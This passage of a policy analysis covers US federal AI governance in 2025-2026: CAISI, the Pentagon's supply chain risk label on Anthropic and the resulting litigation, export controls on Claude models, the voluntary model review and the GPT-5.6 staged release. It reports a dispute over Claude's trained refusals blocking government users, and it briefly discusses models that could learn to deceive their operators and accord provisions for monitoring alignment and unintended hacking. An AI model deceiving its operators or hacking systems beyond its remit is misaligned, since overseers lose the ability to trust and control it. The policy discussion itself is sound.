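Biden's framework on how security agencies may use AI presumably ended at the same time, as part of the "associated guidance." Trump set a deadline of September 3, 2026, for both a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. He kept some limits in the memorandum itself, but only as general principles. These include bans on using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance.

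### From AISI to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) survived the revocation of the 2023 order because the Commerce Department had set it up under its existing powers, not under the order. The institute was part of NIST, the department's standards agency. After the revocation, ARI, an advocacy group that supported the institute, said the institute's staff would continue their work unless Trump told Commerce to change course. ARI also warned that the institute would face intense scrutiny because its original justification was gone.

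On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he said that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." AISI's standards had been voluntary, so no one had been legally required to follow them.

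Lutnick gave national security a larger place in the center's mission. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction that the center focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The center would also look for malign foreign influence in AI systems built by adversaries. Lutnick did not name civil rights, which Biden had included in the institute's testing. He did not name autonomy either, although "such as" left room for it.

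Other parts of the job barely changed. A NIST (2025) presentation described CAISI as industry's government "primary point of contact" for testing, almost the same words Biden had used for AISI. Biden had wanted tests for "safety, security, and trustworthiness," while NIST now wrote of "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI. ARI's Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That was true of the testing program, but not of the range of harms the center was supposed to study.

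The center remained short of money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The think tank IFP calculated that a loan from a federal technology fund, made before the center was renamed, raised its budget to about $15 million. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version of that work. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported.

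The administration then asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, even though the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from about $844 million to $729 million (NIST, 2026). That would pay for roughly IFP's minimal version.

The center's leadership was less stable than its funding. Commerce hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Other staff also left.

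In June 2026 reports emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish where possible. In his letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he praised the center for publicly evaluating DeepSeek's Chinese models and warning American businesses about security flaws. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing but wanted it to work with CAISI.

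By November the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it was still not publishing its results. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared political appointees might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would have trouble detecting altered or buried findings while the results stay secret.

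On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the center its own basis in law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing the center, but it would not guarantee the money, because Congress appropriates funds separately.

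### Does one signature end it?

Critics of government by executive order argue that the next president can easily revoke whatever an order creates. The reporting duty supports their argument, since it lasted less than 15 months.

The loss may have mattered in 2026. IFP describes a federal government "largely unprepared" for the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, and weeks after Mythos appeared, the government's cybersecurity agency still could not use it. IFP mainly blames a shortage of money and expertise. But regular reports on planned training and on companies' own hacking tests could have given Commerce some notice, if the models were over the threshold and someone had time to read the reports.

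The reporting duty was easy to revoke because it rested on the president's discretion, not because it drew on national security authority. Trump just as easily revoked Biden's orders on workers' health and on a minimum wage for federal contractors, neither of which depended on national security. The DPA permits a president to question companies but does not require it. If Congress had required Commerce to collect the reports, Trump could not have ended the duty by revoking an order.

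Even if Commerce had finished the quarterly reporting rule before January 2025, developers might have stopped reporting within weeks. Commerce would have had to write a new rule to remove it, but Trump had told agencies to grant all available exemptions until such changes were final.

The testing program is the best evidence against the critics. NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on the revoked order, and Commerce signed agreements with more developers in 2026. These arrangements lasted partly because companies were bound only by terms they had accepted, so neither the industry nor a president opposed to regulation had much reason to end them. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

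The center's recent history also weakens the argument from survival. Without a public order from the president, officials could halt its publications, leave it without a permanent director and change whom its staff reported to. Developers could still submit models for testing in November 2026, as they could in 2024, but the public could no longer expect to learn the results.

Policies that are easy to revoke have some advantages. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump was keeping a campaign promise when he revoked it. A compute threshold written into statute might have remained in force long after it stopped identifying the most dangerous models. A president can also reinstate such policies as quickly as he can revoke them. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he had revoked. He did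 not restore the duty to report, although section 705 was still available.

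## Compulsion: export controls and the supply chain risk label

In 2026 the Trump administration let AI companies decline its tests, but it twice used compulsory powers against one of them, Anthropic. In March the Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Anthropic's Claude models. It had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of the newest Claude models, out of concern about what foreigners might do with them. Officials cited national security both times.

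### The terms in dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a good relationship between the agencies and Anthropic until the end of 2025. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and fire on a target without a human decision.

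In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans very well.

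The government argued that military decisions should not depend on a supplier's approval. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable," but that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. In the government's view, a commander under missile attack could not sensibly wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belong to the military. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

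Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### Whether Title I could compel Anthropic

Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. The relevant part of the Act is Title I, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. The legal strength of the threat depends on what the department would have ordered.

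The department would have had a strong legal basis for ordering more of what Anthropic already sold. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, was an existing service with an obvious defense use. The department could have told Anthropic to fill defense orders before those from banks and software firms.

An order for Claude without the two restrictions would have been harder to defend. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could say that its military usage policy had always contained both restrictions. The government could answer that the phrase means price, credit and delivery, and that Congress did not pass a wartime supply law to let suppliers choose the army's missions. The government's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but Title I doesn't expressly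 let a president write contract terms.

Winning that argument might have changed little in practice. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the restrictions technically or see how the department used its models. Claude's training, however, makes it decline some requests even if the contract allows them. To change that behavior, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, because it can't patch a finished model like ordinary software.

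An order to train such a replacement would have been for a new product, and Commerce's rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. But GM was already preparing to build them with a partner and did not go to court. Anthropic probably would have gone to court, and it could also have raised a free speech claim, since it trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, and rewriting them on government orders looks something like compelled speech.

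Lin pointed out that using the DPA would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, whereas the supply chain label implied that it was a threat. A supplier can be both, as when a country relies on an unfriendly neighbor for heating gas. But the two remedies conflict, because Title I of the DPA would have kept Claude in the Pentagon's systems and the label removed it.

### Two laws, one label

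On the afternoon of February 27, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to label the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic," effective immediately. He made the formal determinations on March 3, under two laws that define "supply chain risk" differently.

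| | Section 3252, a defense procurement provision from 2010 | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
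| Notice to the company | The statute does not require advance notice | Required first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result by December 2026 | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld (September 25), with a request for rehearing |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress wrote section 3252 because it worried that buying from a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through the products it bought. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

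The label's legal effect was much narrower than the restriction Hegseth announced in his post. Under section 3252, the department could exclude Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems, such as those that direct troops or control weapons. A shipbuilder with Navy contracts could still have used Claude to answer customers' emails, but under the post it would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic to keep those contracts. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for this broader restriction.

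Companies and agencies reacted to the posts anyway. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. The Treasury stopped using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which Biden had told to test models for nuclear risks, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

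### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 Act must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the two directives and the section 3252 label on March 26. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 label (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of a court managing military purchases during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned contractors that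 they still had duties under the 2018 Act, regardless of what the California court had suspended.

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and saw no reason to suspect sabotage by a company that had stated its objections openly. She also noticed that the government's explanation had changed. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it, the government turned to the concern that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the department and its contractors test each new version before using it, and that many other software suppliers could try the same thing.

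She concluded that Anthropic stood out because it had argued with the department in public. Hegseth had accused it of a "master class in arrogance," and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, because Michael had written the assessment himself while negotiating the contract. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

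The ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, agreed that officials cannot end judicial review by saying "national security." But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was legally right, because the section 4713 label was still in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

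The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would do what it needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorized.

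Katsas rejected the speech claim because, in his view, the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its support for AI regulation. He rejected the due process claim because the department had notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) had told the court that it received the notice on March 4 and the determination behind it on March 19. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

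Lin examined what appear to be the same incidents and found them much less significant. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic quickly worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. Before February 27, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation.

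The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Under the 2018 Act, the government did not have to call Anthropic an adversary. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests Congress was thinking of hidden interference. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling for contractors in general.

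The requirement to consider less intrusive measures also favors the critics, because a department that doubts a supplier can test each new version, refuse updates or buy from someone else. The department's best counterargument is that its contractors also use Claude, so ending its own purchases would not keep the model out of a missile maker's software. This is a real problem, although Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors.

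On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work.

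### When a refusal becomes a risk

Both laws clearly apply to a router with a secret channel to a hostile intelligence service. Someone has tampered with the product without the buyer's knowledge, and an adversary benefits.

Suppose an American company sells the Army digital maps but refuses to let it use them for drone strikes. On Lin's reading of section 3252, the company is just a stubborn supplier, not a supply chain risk. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, the answer may depend on the product. If the maps are finished files, the company has no way to manipulate them. If it sends out a new edition every month, an official could fear that the next one will leave out the targets, and that fear resembles the one Katsas accepted. Most modern software is also updated regularly. A company that refuses a term about price or liability should be safe under both laws, because the disagreement gives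 it no reason to change how the product works.

A harder example is a model that refuses to help an Army laboratory grow a dangerous pathogen for vaccine research. The developer trained it to refuse because terrorists might make the same request. The 2018 definition has no exception for safeguards, and the D.C. Circuit counted earlier refusals in the government's favor. A developer that reduced misuse risk in the way Biden's officials wanted could therefore give the Pentagon evidence for a supply chain risk label. The parties would probably agree on a special version, as they had with Claude Gov, but the law puts the developer in a weak position to negotiate.

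Both definitions require a person who might do the harm. If a model learned during training to deceive its operators, without anyone intending it, it is hard to say that anyone sabotaged or manipulated it. Michael's memo mentioned hidden biases and models that "drift," but the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

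### The June 12 controls

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, a license notice that takes effect without a public rulemaking. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, Anthropic needed an individual license before sharing either model with a foreign national anywhere in the world.

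Lutnick's stated reason was a fear that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). That matches the regulation he cited, which lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. But the letter also covered people with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a schoolteacher in Toronto. Commerce could reply that a rule limited to Russian officers would not stop them, because they are unlikely to give their real names and nationalities when they open accounts.

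The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick also cited, allows interim controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process Congress told the president to set up. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. He has a fair argument if the regulation was enough by itself, but if the letter needed the statute's authority over emerging technologies, he would have to show that an earlier process had identified models like these.

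Anthropic would have had trouble testing that in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Lin used to strike down the section 3252 label. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but it usually can't ask a judge to decide whether Commerce's reasons were sound.

Anthropic objected more to the government's method than to its aim. XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The government's best defense is speed, because a public rulemaking takes months and a model that finds software flaws can do damage in its first week.

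American customers lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. An email address, a credit card and a US location don't show citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If Anthropic had had such checks, Americans would have kept access under the same letter.

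Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. About two weeks after the first letter, it dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says this followed a Commerce review of the security concerns, on which Anthropic worked with the government. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1.

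### What counts as an export

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export," treated as a shipment to that person's home country. The rule therefore covers a Canadian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa, even if she never takes anything across a border. It long predates AI and makes sense for blueprints, since an engineer can carry home what she has learned. Permanent residents are also foreign nationals, but Commerce's rules don't count them as foreign persons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as covering foreign persons, so permanent residents should have been exempt. Anthropic's announcement referred to foreign nationals, and a cautious company would have blocked permanent residents as well as temporary visa holders.

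The deeper difficulty is that neither engineer receives the model. They type questions, and a computer in a data center sends back answers. Commerce had generally treated the use of software on someone else's server as a service, which is not an export if the customer gets no copy. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend the controls to access as well as to the models themselves. The change has a good practical basis, because a spy who wants to break into a power company needs only the model's answers, so controls on copies alone would miss most of the danger. But Congress wrote the law around the transfer of goods, software and technology, and a court could reasonably require Congress to say explicitly that the law also covers answers.

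Published weights are even harder to control. Commerce's regulations generally exclude published software and technology, since nobody can restrict access to what anyone may download. A Biden-era rule on exporting the weights of the largest models, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, exempted published weights for this reason. So export controls work best on a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off an abuser, and do little about one that gives an equally capable model to everyone, including the Russian officer. Commerce could try to send a letter before publication, but lawyers would then argue about whether posting a file on a public website is an export that needs a license or publication, which the rules exempt.

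### Oversight or procurement

The June controls were a crude form of oversight of model risks. Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of what they could help people do, and lifted the restriction after a review. But the restriction was based on citizenship, so if Anthropic had been able to check it, American criminals could have kept using the models while law-abiding foreign nationals lost access.

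The DPA threat and the supply chain label were part of a procurement dispute. Amodei and Hegseth did disagree about a safety question, whether Claude was fit to control weapons, but Anthropic was the one asking for caution. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the models unsafe or insecure. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The National Security Agency began using Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

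The Pentagon had a legitimate worry that its operations might depend on a supplier that could object at a bad moment. Trump's June memorandum on AI for national security agencies addressed that worry for all suppliers by telling agencies to secure contract terms against outside interference. The department could have insisted on such terms in February and bought from another company when Anthropic declined.

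## Voluntary review and the covered frontier model

Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, made federal review of new AI models voluntary. Ten days later, export controls forced Anthropic to take two models off the market, and by the end of June OpenAI was holding back a new model at the White House's request. Critics on the left and right concluded that the administration was in effect licensing AI models. They have a good case, although it rests more on what officials did after Trump signed the order than on the order itself.

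### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the classified test of hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Before designating a model, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Under the Federal Register text, officials share results with developers only "as appropriate," so a company might never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

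Unlike the 2023 compute threshold, the test can catch a small model that its developer has tuned to break into networks, but it misses dangers other than hacking.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The limit in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that press accounts treated the shorter period as critical to winning over a skeptical industry. Thirty days is not long, given that Biden's 2024 memorandum allowed the Energy Department the same time for an initial check of nuclear risks alone.

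The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define "trusted partners", although another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the release to the public. A company that planned to give a model to some banks on October 1 would give officials access on September 1. Under the order, the company could release the model to the public on October 2, a year later or never. The order also does not explain how the timing works for a developer that wants to skip the partners and release to everyone at once.

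Tech Policy Press reported that, before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI." The FDA must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. Both the draft and the final order rejected that approach by disclaiming any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The disclaimer did not stop Commerce from using export control law on June 12, because it applies only to "this section" and a later clause preserves any authority that other laws give to agencies. Another clause denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court. A company that thought officials were running the review as a licensing system would therefore need a claim under a statute or the Constitution to sue them.

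### CAISI's agreements

Trump's order does not name CAISI, the government body with the most experience testing companies' models. It gives Commerce only a consulting role, through the head of NIST. Yet CAISI already had the agreements that made early testing possible.

On May 5, Commerce announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

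Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and testers who see only the refusal cannot tell whether it can. A company that hands over a less protected version is trusting the government to keep it secure.

Commerce also renegotiated the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic had made in 2024, to reflect Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs [memoranda of understanding]." The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering preclearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Companies deciding whether to sign therefore had some reason to think the alternative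 might be a stricter rule.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in late June. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked it to start with a small group of partners instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials in April.

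OpenAI's own tests partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of hacking ability while producing about a third as much text. Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "critical," the worst category in its internal safety policy, although officials had asked for limits on the model. The company acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

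The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer." OpenAI publicly objected to making this the normal procedure because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release.

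CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this in a statement printed in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

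OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after saying that government leaders had given it a green light (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman said his company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but did not describe them. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick."

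Trump's order gave officials until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the framework for the review, so they were improvising when all this happened in June.

### A framework without a public text

On August 3, the administration announced that it had met the deadline. The next day it went over the framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had no plans to publish the framework and that only selected companies would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

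Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official said the administration was talking to many more companies. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask for details of what they called an "unpredictable approach." The text was still secret on October 13, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the text covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

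The good reasons for keeping test questions secret do not apply to the deadlines, the choice of partners or what a company can do if it disagrees with a result. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the benchmark classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Start-ups that have never dealt with the NSA would benefit most.

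### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the controls that companies should establish:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways
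- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether the company has fixed the problems it found
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers more risks than Trump's June order, but it gives officials no role in testing and no say over releases. Each company picks its own auditor. Some signatories had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

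Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor the companies' compliance. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility," while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim that it had misled investors or customers, but that claim would be based on ordinary law, not the accord.

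### Can a company refuse?

A request is voluntary in law if no rule requires the company to agree and refusing carries no penalty. It is voluntary in practice if the company also has no good reason to fear that officials will use some other power against it for refusing.

American courts have dealt before with the difference between persuasion and coercion by officials. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it recommended prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court repeated that officials may persuade but may not coerce. Both rulings protect speech,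 so a developer would first have to convince a judge that releasing a model is speech. Still, it is sensible to ask, as the Court did, whether a reasonable person in the company's position would hear a threat.

Everything in this section is voluntary in law. Whether it is voluntary in practice depends on the company and the model.

A developer whose model is mediocre at hacking can ignore the review because officials have little reason to care. A developer with a strong model can probably also put off signing a testing agreement. Meta had not joined the program by late June, and the only publicly known pressure on it was persuasion, not an export letter.

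The answer is different for a company that has a model like Mythos and is asked to delay it. By the time the White House approached OpenAI, Commerce had shown that it could force a competitor's models offline with one letter, and a court would have been unlikely to second-guess its reasons. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI with the same treatment. Even without a threat, a cautious board would have assumed that refusing might bring a letter, and would have weighed that risk against a delay of a couple of weeks.

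Anthropic had a testing agreement all along, so its experience does not prove that the government punishes companies for refusing to be tested. The government imposed the controls after Anthropic released models that officials feared, and lifted them after talks in which, Smillie reported, the company created additional cybersecurity safeguards. The episode showed other developers that taking part in tests would not protect a release that officials disliked. Companies therefore have a strong reason to seek officials' approval before a release, whatever the order calls the process.

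A developer that publishes its weights has less to fear from an export letter after a release than one that keeps its model on its own servers. Officials know this, so they would have more reason to press such a company before the release. Chinese developers can ignore the review.

Companies sometimes limit releases without any request from the government. Anthropic did so with Mythos in April. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A staged release is therefore not necessarily evidence of government pressure. With GPT-5.6, though, OpenAI said it would have preferred a different approach.

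### The argument that this is licensing

The most detailed version of the argument is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and written by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy there. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that several steps together did.

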